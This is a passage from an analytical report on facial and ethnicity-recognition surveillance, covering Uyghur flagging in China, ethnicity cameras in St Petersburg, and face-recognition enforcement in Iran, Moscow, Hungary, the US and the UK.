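Reviewers are even less reliable on hidden traits, because they have no second picture to compare. Human judges who looked at the men's dating photographs had an AUC of 0.61. If a reviewer of that ability checked the 1,390 daily flags in the table's second row, using a cut-off halfway between the two groups, they would keep about 240 of the 420 correct flags and 410 of the 970 wrong ones. That would raise precision from 30% to 37%. Even this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but both may be reacting to the same feature, such as a beard. At five minutes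 a flag, the work would occupy about 15 people full time, which would give their managers a reason to hurry them.

A reviewer who could identify the trait perfectly would protect everyone wrongly flagged, but would also confirm the identity of everyone the police wanted to find. Human review therefore cannot resolve the objection to correct flags unless the reviewer has the authority to refuse a search because of its purpose. Vendors rarely mean this when they say "a human in the loop".

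### When better accuracy helps

Whether better accuracy helps people depends on what happens to somebody the system flags correctly. If an ambulance comes for a person who has collapsed, better accuracy is good for everyone involved, because it finds more of the people who need help and sends fewer crews to people who are only tying their shoelaces. Unequal errors still matter here, but the group that the software misses more often is the one worse off, because it gets less help.

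A search for a man wanted for a violent assault is a harder case. He has no good reason to object to being found, and fewer false matches mean fewer innocent people questioned. But better accuracy protects those people only if the operator uses some of the improvement to raise the cut-off, and the cameras still scan everyone else who walks past. The legal limits on such searches are unsettled in Britain, where the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner is still waiting for details of a promised law.

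If police stop people, open files on them or prosecute them because of their religion, politics, ethnicity or sexual orientation, greater accuracy makes matters worse, because it exposes more people to treatment that nobody should receive and makes the system more practical to run. Police who get 11,150 flags a day at 13% precision will struggle to act on them, but they could use a list of 1,000 flags at 90%. Inaccuracy therefore offers some protection, except where police are willing to arrest people who were wrongly flagged.

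## Ethnic flagging by the state: China and St Petersburg

The best-documented cases of police labelling the ethnicity of passers-by come from China, where police want to identify Uyghurs, and from St Petersburg, where officials say they are watching migrants. Much of the Chinese evidence consists of tenders, manuals and test reports that researchers found on the open web. A tender shows that a public body wanted the software, a test report shows that engineers tried it, and a manual or brochure shows that a company offered it. Only records from a working system show that police used it, and those are rare.

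### An ethnicity field in the police standards

Chinese authorities issue technical standards that public buyers follow in their tenders, so one line in a standard can affect camera projects across the country. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, traces the ethnicity label to a 2017 draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security, which divided faces into "Uyghur" and "non-Uyghur". The ministry never published the draft, but a police standard published in 2017, GA/T 1400.3, called for systems that detect "ethnicity" and "skin color", without naming any group.

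Henan province adopted a similar standard in 2017, and Shenzhen in 2020. The Shenzhen version specified a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that a person belonged to a particular ethnic group. Healy calls it a Xinjiang standard, but its number has Shenzhen's prefix. These requirements are officially only recommended, though a supplier of the documents advised treating "recommended" as mandatory.

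IPVM, where Healy worked, found that Hikvision and Dahua, the world's two largest makers of surveillance equipment, had co-written police standards that include fields for race and ethnicity. This weakens the defence that manufacturers only supply what their customers order.

A standard shows only what was required on paper, and a database's ethnicity field may be left empty. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group, so police already had this information about anyone they had identified. The standards added a guess, based on the face, about the ethnicity of unidentified people.

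### Twelve tenders outside Xinjiang

IPVM found that between January 2018 and October 2019, public bodies issued at least 12 tenders that required Uyghur labels. None came from Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. The buyers included the police department of Gansu province, a branch of the Beijing police, and the police of Yongtai county in Fujian, who wanted a system with 350 video channels.

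Some of the projects had little to do with ordinary policing. In Yulin, in the southern region of Guangxi, the buyer was a court. In Qingdao, the equipment was for a guard unit of the paramilitary police. In Suqian, in Jiangsu, a scheme to modernise old housing estates required software that would analyse pictures of passers-by for age, gender, glasses and whether they were Uyghur.

These tenders prove that the buyers wanted the label. They do not name the suppliers, and a supplier can promise a function that nobody ever uses. The published national standard mentioned only "ethnicity", so somebody had to add "Uyghur" or copy it from the unpublished draft. A buyer who wanted general population statistics would have had no reason to single out one of the 56 ethnic groups that China recognises.

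### Half a million checks in Sanmenxia

In April 2019 the New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, a city in Henan, had used software that checked about 500,000 times in one month whether a face was Uyghur. It classified the face as Uyghur 2,834 times. Each record included this result alongside fields for gender and sunglasses, and the system stored the pictures so that police could review them later.

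The software therefore flagged 0.57% of the faces it checked, and its false-positive rate cannot have been much higher than that. Even such a low rate could mean that most flags were wrong, because few Uyghurs live in central China. If the rate was 0.5%, about 2,500 of the 2,834 flags were wrong. The figures also count checks rather than people, so one commuter who passed the same camera every morning could account for dozens of them. They don't show how many Uyghurs the software missed.

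This is proof of deployment, which no tender or patent can supply. It does not reveal what the police did with the 2,834 flags.

### "Uyghur alarms" and "Uyghur warnings"

Huawei, the telecoms company, and Megvii, one of China's largest face-recognition firms, tested a "Uyghur alarm" together. A Google search turned up their confidential report, dated 8 January 2018, on Huawei's website. The report lists the alarm among the basic functions of Megvii's system and records that it "passed".

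The test checked whether Megvii's software worked with Huawei's video equipment. A pass probably meant that the alarm appeared where it should, and it is not evidence that the people who triggered it were Uyghurs. Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in the real world. That may be true, since no public document shows the two products being used together. Megvii said that it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups, which is hard to reconcile with a report that treats the alarm as a standard feature of its product.

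Dahua went beyond testing and offered "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" as a face attribute in its kit for outside developers, in the same terms as the ministry's draft. The kit, which also included beard analysis, was on Dahua's website until researchers noticed it and the company deleted it. In December 2019 a company document described "real-time Uyghur warnings" in Heart of City, Dahua's software for police and city authorities. The software could automatically send the police a report when it classified someone on camera as Uyghur.

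Another Dahua document, from March 2020, mentions tracking "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". Healy could not find out how the software was meant to recognise them. He cites reports that the authorities in Xinjiang have treated a full beard, owning knives or visiting a mosque as grounds for suspicion. A camera can detect beards fairly well, so a police force could combine that plausible label with a doubtful one and treat the result as a sign of terrorist inclinations.

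Dahua denied that it had ever developed technology to identify a specific ethnic group, but according to its own documents, it developed and offered such a product. The documents do not show which police forces switched the warnings on.

### Hikvision's product page

At a Chinese conference in 2018, Hikvision demonstrated software for detecting an "ethnic minority", apparently without meaning foreign visitors to notice. The New York Times later reported that the company had begun to phase the feature out in 2018. But in April 2019, Google first indexed a Hikvision product page that advertised a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han, the Chinese majority. The page had been online for about seven months when Hikvision deleted it after questions from IPVM. The company declined to comment.

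In 2020 Hikvision acknowledged that it had offered minority recognition and said that it had cancelled the feature. The page proves that a product with the feature was on the market after that statement, though it contains no evidence of a sale. The page appeared in the same month that Hikvision disclosed it had commissioned an internal human rights review.

### Patents and programming guides

Other Chinese companies described similar labels in patents or in the guides they wrote for programmers. Healy's report to the Uyghur Tribunal collects them:

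| Company | Document | Ethnic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Patent application, July 2018 | Han, Uyghur |
| Intellifusion | Patent application, 2018 | Uyghur |
| Megvii | Patent application, June 2019 | Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, unknown |
| SenseTime | Patent application, July 2019 | The same five, or only Han, non-Han and unknown |
| SensingTech | Patent application, 2019 | Uyghur, as one of two categories |
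| Baidu | Patent application, 2019 | "Ethnicity", with no group named |
| Alibaba Cloud | Programming guide | Whether the face is Uyghur |
| Kingsoft | Programming guide | Uyghur, non-Uyghur |
| Tiandy | Developer kit, July 2020 | "Yellow", "black", "white", "the Uyghurs" |

A patent application shows only that a company described an idea and wanted rights over it. Many never lead to products, and some mention ethnicity only as an example. But SenseTime's example is a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard", which is hard to read as anything except a police request.

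The guides are better evidence because programmers need them to use software a company is offering. Alibaba's guide was for a service that screens online pictures and videos for banned content, so the label was not limited to street cameras. Kingsoft's guide included a sample result with a 48.7% confidence score that a face was Uyghur.

Most of the companies expressed regret or promised changes when reporters asked about these documents. Huawei said ethnicity should never have been in its application and promised to amend it, while Megvii promised to withdraw its own. SenseTime called the reference regrettable and noted that the application predated its code of ethics. Alibaba said it was dismayed and that its cloud division had built the feature only in a test environment. It also said it had removed ethnic labels from its products, but outsiders cannot check that the capability is gone.

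### What happened to the people flagged

There is good evidence about what a flag could lead to in Xinjiang, but it concerns a broader system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines information from many sources and flags people it rates as a possible threat. Healy reports that Hikvision's state-owned parent company, CETC, helped design the platform, and that cameras with face recognition and "wifi sniffers" are critical parts of it. The sniffers record the unique identifiers of nearby phones, which helps connect a phone with a face.

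In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged were detained. The bulletin does not break the flags down by source, so it is unclear how many, if any, began with a camera's guess about ethnicity.

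Guessing ethnicity may have mattered less in Xinjiang than elsewhere, because the great majority of residents in its southern counties are Uyghur and the label would do little to narrow a search. Location can be more informative. Under a $46 million contract in Moyu County, Hikvision was to install face-recognition cameras at the entrance of each of 967 mosques. Its $53 million contract in Pishan County included surveillance for a re-education camp. Hikvision has claimed that it neither controls nor knows how its technology is used in Xinjiang, but it was to help run some of these installations for years, and the Pishan agreement lasts until 2040.

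Dahua had even more business in the region, with nearly $1 billion in known contracts. One of them, in Yarkant County, was worth $686 million, or about $807 for each of the county's 850,000 residents. Under it, Dahua was to build a surveillance network and several police stations and operate them for nine years. The contracts show that the two firms supplied and partly ran the cameras, but not that the Uyghur label was running on them.

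An ethnicity label is a much more useful filter in the rest of China, where few Uyghurs live. According to the New York Times, police systems kept records of Uyghurs' comings and goings for officers to search later. The newspaper also quoted marketing by CloudWalk, another face-recognition firm, for software that raised an alarm if one Uyghur lived in a neighbourhood and six appeared within 20 days, so a group of visiting friends could trigger it.

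No public document from Sanmenxia or the 12 tender sites records a flag leading to a visit, an arrest or a file. Some flags may have led to police questioning and others may never have been read. The Chinese government does not usually discuss ethnicity software in public, but it has defended its broader surveillance of Xinjiang as necessary to counter terrorism.

### Sanctions and a complaint in Paris

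In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime and the face-recognition company Yitu on its Entity List, citing abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. American suppliers need a licence to export to firms on this list. The department added CloudWalk and Intellifusion in 2020 and Tiandy in 2022. Huawei had been on the list since May 2019 for reasons unrelated to Uyghurs.

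The restriction could hurt the listed companies because some Chinese projects depended on American parts. IPVM found that projects with Uyghur analytics had specified Intel and NVIDIA chips. Intel condemned this use, while NVIDIA did not comment. Even so, Hikvision reported revenue of 63.5 billion yuan, about $10 billion, in 2020, its first full year on the list. Most of its customers are in China, and the list does not stop them from buying its products.

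The industry was slow to respond. When IPVM asked the Security Industry Association, an American trade body, about Hikvision's membership in 2019, the association said only that it would probably issue a statement if its board reviewed a member's status. The association expelled Dahua in June 2021.

In 2025 the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation based in Munich, filed a criminal complaint in Paris against the French subsidiaries of Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua, accusing them of complicity in crimes against humanity. A complaint is a request for an investigation and does not establish that the accusations are true. The differences between these documents matter in such a case because evidence that a company designed an ethnic alarm is easy to find, but a prosecutor would also have to connect the company's conduct with what happened to particular people.

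### St Petersburg: from 8,000 cameras to 50,000

In February 2025 Oleg Kapitanov, who heads St Petersburg's committee on interethnic relations, said his committee had signed a contract for licences for software to recognise ethnicity on 8,000 of the city's 102,000 cameras. The contract cost 38.4 million roubles, or 4,800 roubles a camera, as reported in The Moscow Times' *St. Petersburg to Introduce Ethnicity Recognition Software in CCTV Cameras* (2025).

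Kapitanov wanted to prevent "ethnic enclaves" and social tension. Biometric Update's *St. Petersburg plans to introduce ethnicity recognition to monitor migrants* reports that he connected the plan with hostility to migrants after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, which the authorities blamed on citizens of Tajikistan. Officials also said the data would help them estimate how many staff a large public event needed, and where to send volunteers and police officers who spoke particular languages. Kapitanov called the system a statistical tool.

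Six months later, on 25 August 2025, another official described a different use. Igor Nikonov of the committee for information technology told a preliminary hearing on the city budget that the software could detect concentrations of particular groups in particular districts, and that law enforcement agencies then made decisions to ensure order. www1.ru's *Cameras in St. Petersburg Learn to Recognize Up to Six Types* (2025) reported this alongside Kapitanov's earlier description. According to The Insider, Nikonov also said that police could use the system to monitor gatherings of immigrants and to find "rubber" apartments, overcrowded homes where many migrants register their address.

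By then about 50,000 cameras had the function. Neither outlet explains why the figure is so much higher than the 8,000 covered by the first licence. At the same price per camera, the other 42,000 would have cost about 200 million roubles more. The city may have bought further licences or negotiated a cheaper deal. Nikonov may also have counted every camera the software could be switched to, even if it analyses only some of them at a time. Until the city publishes the contracts, the first licence's price of 38.4 million roubles can't be taken as the price of the larger system.

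A company called Hitech-Integratsiya won the contract, but its name does not show whose software the cameras run. An earlier investigation, IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm*, found that four suppliers to the Russian government offered software with ethnicity analytics: AxxonSoft, NtechLab, Tevian and VisionLabs. One of the four then removed the function because it conflicted with the firm's ethical standards.

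### Six types of appearance

Nikonov listed five categories: people from the Caucasus, Central Asians, East Asians, Europeans, and people of African descent. The sixth may be South Asians, whom earlier reports had mentioned.

None of these is a legal status. Chechens and Dagestanis come from the Caucasus and are Russian citizens, and many Buryats, whose homeland is in Siberia, would probably count as East Asian. Software that looks for migrants this way will flag many Russians and miss migrants from Belarus or Moldova who look "European".

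Russian police also have no easy way to check the label. Meduza's *Officials in St. Petersburg are about to equip surveillance cameras* reports that Valery Fadeyev, chair of the presidential Human Rights Council, called the plan degrading to human dignity and objected that Russian passports do not even state ethnicity. Konstantin Zatulin, a member of parliament who wants police to have full information about offenders, including their ethnicity, doubted that anyone could determine ethnicity from a recording without talking to the person. Alexandra Dokuchayeva, deputy director of a state-affiliated institute, predicted that the cameras would only cause discord.

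These critics do not usually oppose the Russian police. They objected before the expansion, and six months later six times as many cameras had the function.

### What the police decisions were

Nikonov did not say what decisions the police had made. Meduza, citing the broadcaster Radio Svoboda, reports that Russian police have raided migrants' homes and workplaces since the Crocus attack, and that officials have forcibly registered some people at military enlistment offices. No public evidence links the map of "Central Asian" faces to these raids, but if it guided any in St Petersburg, a statistical label could have had severe consequences.

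The city could also connect the label to named people. According to www1.ru, officials were considering a project to compare foreigners' personal data, photographs and residence permits. The state already holds much of this data. *O novyh sposobah normah i tehnologiyah slezhki za inostrannymi grazhdanami v RF*, Troiczkij's study of how Russia monitors foreigners, reports that border officers collect biometric data and refuse entry to anyone who will not provide it. The state also keeps a "digital profile" of each foreigner, with addresses, border crossings, jobs, tax records and medical checks. Troiczkij finds no clear limit on which agencies can see the profile, and reports that the biometric data feed the face-recognition systems connected to cameras.

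An operator could therefore use the ethnicity map to choose a building, face recognition to identify the people who enter it, and the profiles to decide whom to visit. Each step uses ordinary technology, but there is no proof that St Petersburg has combined them.

Nikonov promised figures on solved crimes at the end of 2025. The city does not appear to have published any for the ethnicity function. In September 2026 Dmitriev reported that the network had expanded to its first shopping centre, with 50 cameras at the entrances and on the surrounding land. His article lists playgrounds and beaches among the places covered but does not mention ethnicity detection. Even a high number of solved crimes would prove little without a comparison, because police would have solved some of the same cases with ordinary footage.

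### How the two cases compare

In China, the ministry drafted the ethnicity label, manufacturers helped write the standards, and local buyers put the label in their tenders. In St Petersburg, a city committee for relations between ethnic groups bought the first licences, and a technology committee soon described how the police used them. A council that wants to keep such a label out therefore needs to check more than the police budget, including whether the data format its tender refers to has an ethnicity field. A procurement officer may have copied the field from a vendor's template without noticing.

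The stated purposes differ too. Chinese buyers wanted software that picked out members of one minority, and Dahua offered to alert the police to each of them. St Petersburg's officials speak of concentrations, but software still has to label each person before it can count a group. If the system stores those labels with the pictures, police can go back from the total to the individuals. A promise to use the software only for statistics protects individuals only if it discards their labels immediately and nobody can switch that off. As the CloudWalk alarm shows, the total alone can also do harm, because police may treat the presence of a few members of a minority as a reason to act.

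Neither government seems to have asked for serious evidence of accuracy. The Chinese draft set a minimum of 70%, and St Petersburg's officials gave no figure. Errors have different consequences in the two places. A Chinese officer can read a person's ethnic group on an identity card, which corrects a false flag but confirms the person as a target if the flag was right. In St Petersburg, an officer can check citizenship, but the software was not presented as detecting that, so a Dagestani with a Russian passport may have to prove repeatedly that he is not a migrant.

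Outsiders learned of the Chinese labels mainly because companies had left papers online, and the firms that replied were worried about foreign customers. Russians could at least read about the St Petersburg plan in advance, and some well-connected people criticised it in public. ADC Memorial compared the plan with recommendations from the UN committee on racial discrimination, which include defining a system's purpose before buying it, considering a trial under independent supervision, and letting researchers examine the code. St Petersburg has not announced any of these steps. In both countries, the people whose faces the software labelled had no evident way to find out their label or challenge it.

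## From camera to penalty: dress, protest and immigration enforcement

There is almost no public record of what happened to the people flagged by ethnicity software in China and St Petersburg. It is easier to trace how a camera image leads to a penalty in Iran, Moscow and American immigration enforcement, and Hungary set out most of the process in a law. In these cases the software mainly identifies people. A legislature, an officer or a member of the public has already decided what to look for, such as uncovered hair, a banned march or a person who looks foreign.

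### Iran: a text message to the car's owner

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In April 2023 the police began using cameras to enforce this, concentrating on women in cars because a number plate can be traced to the car's owner. A camera or an officer records the plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman, and the owner gets a text message at the phone number listed in the vehicle register. The first message is a warning. Later ones can order the owner to keep the car off the road for a set period, and after that the police can impound it or send the case to court.

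In July 2023, Amnesty International repeated a police spokesman's figures for the first two months. The police had sent almost a million warnings and 133,174 orders to take a car off the road, confiscated 2,000 cars (about one for every 500 warnings), and referred more than 4,000 people to the courts as repeat offenders. The police had a reason to make enforcement look extensive, but the proportions are plausible because a text message costs almost nothing, while impounding a car takes an officer and a tow truck.

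Iranian police also take reports from the public through a phone app called Nazer, which the UN fact-finding mission set up after Mahsa Amini died in police custody in 2022 described in March 2025. Police and approved members of the public use the app to report a vehicle's plate, location and the time when they see an unveiled woman in it. The app alerts the police and triggers a text to the vehicle's owner. In September 2024 the authorities extended it to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

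None of this requires trait detection, because the person holding the phone notices the woman's hair and the computer only matches the license plate to the car's owner. The message goes to the owner even if someone else was driving, so a father or an employer may learn what a woman was wearing and have a reason to stop her.

Two other methods that the mission reported are harder to classify. According to Voice of America's summary, quoted in the fiercely partisan article *Iran and Tyranny* (Makhmudov, Watanabe and Walker, 2026), the authorities used drones in Tehran and southern Iran to monitor hijab compliance, and reportedly installed facial recognition at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran. Facial recognition can identify a student who walks through a gate, but a guard or software still has to notice that she has no headscarf. Software could do this because a camera at a gate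 can capture a headscarf well. If software does this, the gate combines trait detection with identification, and its accuracy makes things worse for the women it catches.

The cameras have not made women obey Iran's hijab law. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, an article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reports that street patrols have largely vanished and uncovered hair is commonplace, although the law remains. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* describes the opposite trend, with a new Tehran court for "moral security" and, according to BBC Persian, a renewed presence of morality police. Both may be right about different places or months, since Kaviani also calls the change uneven and contested.

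Karimi and Lister (2026), in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, found that the authorities seemed wary of a crackdown while they dealt with the aftermath of war. Technology had made unveiled women easy to find, but punishing very large numbers of them was still politically risky. Officials were instead putting pressure on businesses by closing those that did not enforce the dress code, which inspectors can do without software. They closed at least seven cafes and restaurants in Tehran on 19 July 2026, and ten cafes in South Khorasan province.

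Women who receive these penalties have little chance of an independent remedy. The UN mission can collect evidence for future prosecutions, but it cannot cancel a fine or return a car.

### Moscow: a cardboard figure on the metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram. A week later they arrested Glukhin in the metro, and he said officers told him that the facial-recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for demonstrating with a "quickly (de)assembled object" without notifying the authorities.

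Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it or tell him. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account anyway, since the Russian government did not clearly deny it and nothing else explained how police had identified him so quickly. On 4 July 2023, in *Glukhin v. Russia*, the court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and was refusing to carry out new judgments.

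His case shows two separate uses of face recognition. Police could first compare the Telegram pictures with a database to get his name, then put his name or face on a watchlist for live cameras in the metro. Neither step involves guessing his politics, which he had written on a banner. But if police fill a watchlist with people who have attended protests, every match works as a political label, which officers attached when they added the person to the list.

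In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Reuters also described officers stopping activists and journalists in the metro on public holidays, apparently to keep them away from possible protests. These preventive stops may not lead to a charge, so the person has less to appeal against than someone who is fined.

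In more recent cases described by EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, police detained several people in the days after Alexei Navalny's funeral on 1 March 2024, reportedly having identified them from street cameras or online videos. Which source the police used matters for safeguards, because switching off live cameras would not stop them from searching mourners' own videos.

Moscow had around 230,000 cameras, roughly 77,000 of them connected to facial recognition, according to July 2024 figures cited by the agency. The metro also offers Face Pay, which lets passengers pay by linking a photograph to their bank and travel cards. The service started in October 2021 and spread to several other cities between August 2024 and March 2025. Passengers join for convenience, but the police could use the same photographs and cameras, and the agency's account does not show how separate the payment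 and police systems are.

### Hungary: a face search for any petty offence

Before Hungary banned Pride marches, its police could use facial recognition only for crimes and for petty offences that carried a custodial sentence, according to Civic Space Watch's *Law bans Pride and expands facial recognition surveillance*. On 18 March 2025 parliament extended its use to every petty offence and, in the same package, made it an offence to take part in a banned assembly. The vote was 136 to 27, according to Washington Blade (2025). Four rights groups complained in a joint statement, published by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), that the bill went through parliament within a day.

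The ban relied on a 2021 child-protection law, which prohibited showing minors content that "promotes or displays" homosexuality or gender reassignment. The new rules required police to prohibit any assembly that would do so. Biometric Update reported a maximum fine of about €550 for attending a banned assembly.

Simon, Iwańska and colleagues (2025), in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, worked out from the legislation how a search would run:

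1. Police film the assembly, as they commonly do, and take a still image of a face from the video.
2. They send the still to a system at the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, which converts the face into a biometric template.
3. The system compares the template with a register built from identity cards, passports and driving licences, as well as criminal and asylum records.
4. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and a police officer decides which of them, if any, is the person in the picture.

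The analysis comes from digital-rights lawyers who opposed the law and had asked the police to confirm their reading. They say officers could connect to the system directly during a demonstration. EU rules limit live identification more strictly than later searches, so whether such a search counts as "real-time" affects its legality.

The fourth step resembles the description searches that always return a top twenty. If the system sets no minimum score, a search for a foreign visitor who is not in the register will still return five Hungarians. An officer who expects the marcher to be among them may choose the closest match, and the wrong person could then be fined for attending a march on the other side of the country.

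Checking the matches would not have made mass fines impractical. Suppose police had clear pictures of 100,000 marchers and an officer spent one minute checking each marcher's set of five faces. That would take about 1,670 hours, or a little over 20 eight-hour days for ten officers. At the maximum fine, the penalties would total €55 million. Appeals and unclear pictures would add a great deal of work, but a state that wanted to fine a crowd this size could plausibly manage it.

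Many people marched despite that threat. Police banned Budapest Pride, but the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event, and it went ahead on 28 June 2025. *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026) describes the crowd as the largest yet, in the hundreds of thousands. The organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000. In July police announced that they would not take action against people who had simply attended. There seems to be no public evidence that they ran any of the footage through the facial recognition system.

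The organisers fared worse. Prosecutors charged Karácsony and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised a banned Pride march in Pécs, and Hungary's supreme court upheld the bans. Biometric Update reports that rights groups asked the European Commission to open proceedings against Hungary. A spokesman said the Commission would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*.

Viktor Orbán's party lost the election in April 2026, and on 21 April the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the relevant part of the child-protection law breached EU law. Prosecutors then dropped both sets of charges because of the ruling. Police allowed the 2026 march although the ban had not been repealed. Szabolcs Hegyi of TASZ, a Hungarian civil-liberties group, told Czene that this raised the suspicion that police apply the assembly law according to the politics of the day. Police could have cited the court's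 ruling as their reason, but had not publicly done so.

In June six organisations asked the new government to repeal the assembly ban and the penalties for participants, and to restore the earlier wording of the facial-recognition law (HVG, *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő*, 2026). On 13 October parliament rewrote the child-protection law by 139 votes to 51, according to Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026). The revised text drops the references to sexual and gender diversity.

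That removes much of the basis for banning Pride. But Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions no change to the facial-recognition rules, and says rights advocates called for a review of other discriminatory provisions. The power to run a face search over jaywalking may therefore still be in force, in which case a government could use it against the next assembly it bans.

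### United States: a scan in the street

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use to identify people they meet. An agent photographs somebody's face, and the app compares it with pictures in government databases. A match brings up a name and immigration details. 404 Media, an American technology news site, revealed the app in June 2025. The underlying technology came from the border, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). Unlike travellers at an airport, people walking down a street usually don't expect an officer to check their face against a photograph.

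Agents, not the app, choose whom to stop and scan. In a video from the Chicago area in autumn 2025, agents stopped a teenager on a bicycle who told them he was an American citizen but had no identity card with him. One agent then asked another whether he could "do facial", and the second pointed a phone at the boy.

The US Supreme Court gave agents some room for such choices in September 2025, when it suspended an order restricting immigration stops around Los Angeles in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*. The order had barred agents from basing stops only on four things, alone or together: apparent ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and the kind of work somebody does. The majority gave no reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, wrote that ethnicity alone cannot justify a stop but can count as one relevant factor. The decision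 affects whose faces agents get close enough to scan, although the case did not concern facial recognition.

**Minnesota.** In early 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both agencies, had thousands of agents in Minneapolis, St Paul and the rest of Minnesota for an operation called Metro Surge. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that the app was integral to the operation, and that agents picked out protesters, people observing them, and people in places they assumed immigrants used. Some of the people agents recorded were American citizens.

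The city of Minneapolis estimated that the operation led to 4,000 arrests and cost the community and the city government $700 million. Neither figure measures the app's effect. Some of the 4,000 people would already have been on a target list, and agents may have scanned others only after deciding to arrest them. To judge the app's contribution, an outsider would need to know how many scans agents made, how many produced a match, and how many matches led to an arrest that would not otherwise have happened.

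Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times nationwide. According to an internal DHS document published by 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

**Wrong matches.** The best-documented error comes from Oregon, where agents scanned a woman's face twice during an immigration raid and the app returned two different names, both wrong, according to a January 2026 report by 404 Media. The account emerged from an agent's court testimony. One case isn't enough to calculate an error rate, but it shows that agents in the field sometimes get a wrong name. A scan that finds no match can also mislead them, because a citizen who has never applied for a passport or crossed a border may have no picture in the databases.

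The consequences depend on how much an agent relies on the phone's result. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the department, said ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. If an officer does so, the person cannot use a document to correct a wrong match on the spot.

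**DHS defended the app** in statements to reporters in early 2026, calling it a lawful tool for checking identity and immigration status. It said the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold, searches only limited CBP immigration data and does not collect material from social media. It also said no court had blocked or restricted the app. The search of border data is narrower than some critics imply. But an app with a high threshold should usually return no name for a poor picture, and this one returned two for the woman in Oregon. DHS could settle much of this dispute by publishing the threshold and a count of confirmed errors.

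Gurmu and her co-authors make a good case that Black migrants are more exposed to scans, as Rite Aid's customers in non-white neighbourhoods were. Their evidence on accuracy is weaker because they rely on *Gender Shades*, which did not test face matching. The National Physical Laboratory's results for Black women support their concern better, although the laboratory tested a different product.

The courts have so far dealt more with arrests than with the app. In February 2026, in a class action over immigration raids, a federal judge in Oregon barred agents there from arresting people without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape. Such an order does not stop agents from photographing people, but it can protect someone the app has misidentified, because a match alone does not show that the person is likely to escape.

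In another case, people who had been watching ICE agents in Maine sued the government. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records show how ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's screening systems. An observer who did nothing unlawful could then face extra questions when she returns from a holiday abroad, and she would find it hard to trace them to a record an agent made months earlier.

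Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand other agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. Local police who stop a driver for a broken tail light could then run an immigration check that previously only a federal agent could make. Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, reports that ICE is also building a common data layer across its enforcement systems and already uses 12 AI applications.

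### United Kingdom: the same van, a different list

There is much less public evidence about live facial recognition in British immigration enforcement, and nothing comparable to Minnesota has come to light. British police do have vans with live facial recognition, which could be used for this purpose. Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026), a digest of local news, records four arrests from one such deployment in Southampton, for alleged offences including fraud.

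That van could be used for immigration enforcement without new cameras or software. Someone would only have to expand the watchlist to include people who had overstayed a visa or ignored a removal order. Passers-by could not tell the difference, and the published total of arrests might not show it. An assessor therefore needs to know which bodies can add names to the list and for what reasons, and should ask for arrests broken down by those reasons.

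Police and immigration authorities already both have access to immigration photographs. According to figures published in 2025 by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, British police searched the Home Office's immigration pictures 102 times in 2024, up from 16 the year before. In these searches police used stored immigration images for policing, which is the reverse of using police cameras to find migrants. The numbers are small, but people provided those photographs to apply for a visa, and most would not have expected the police to search them.

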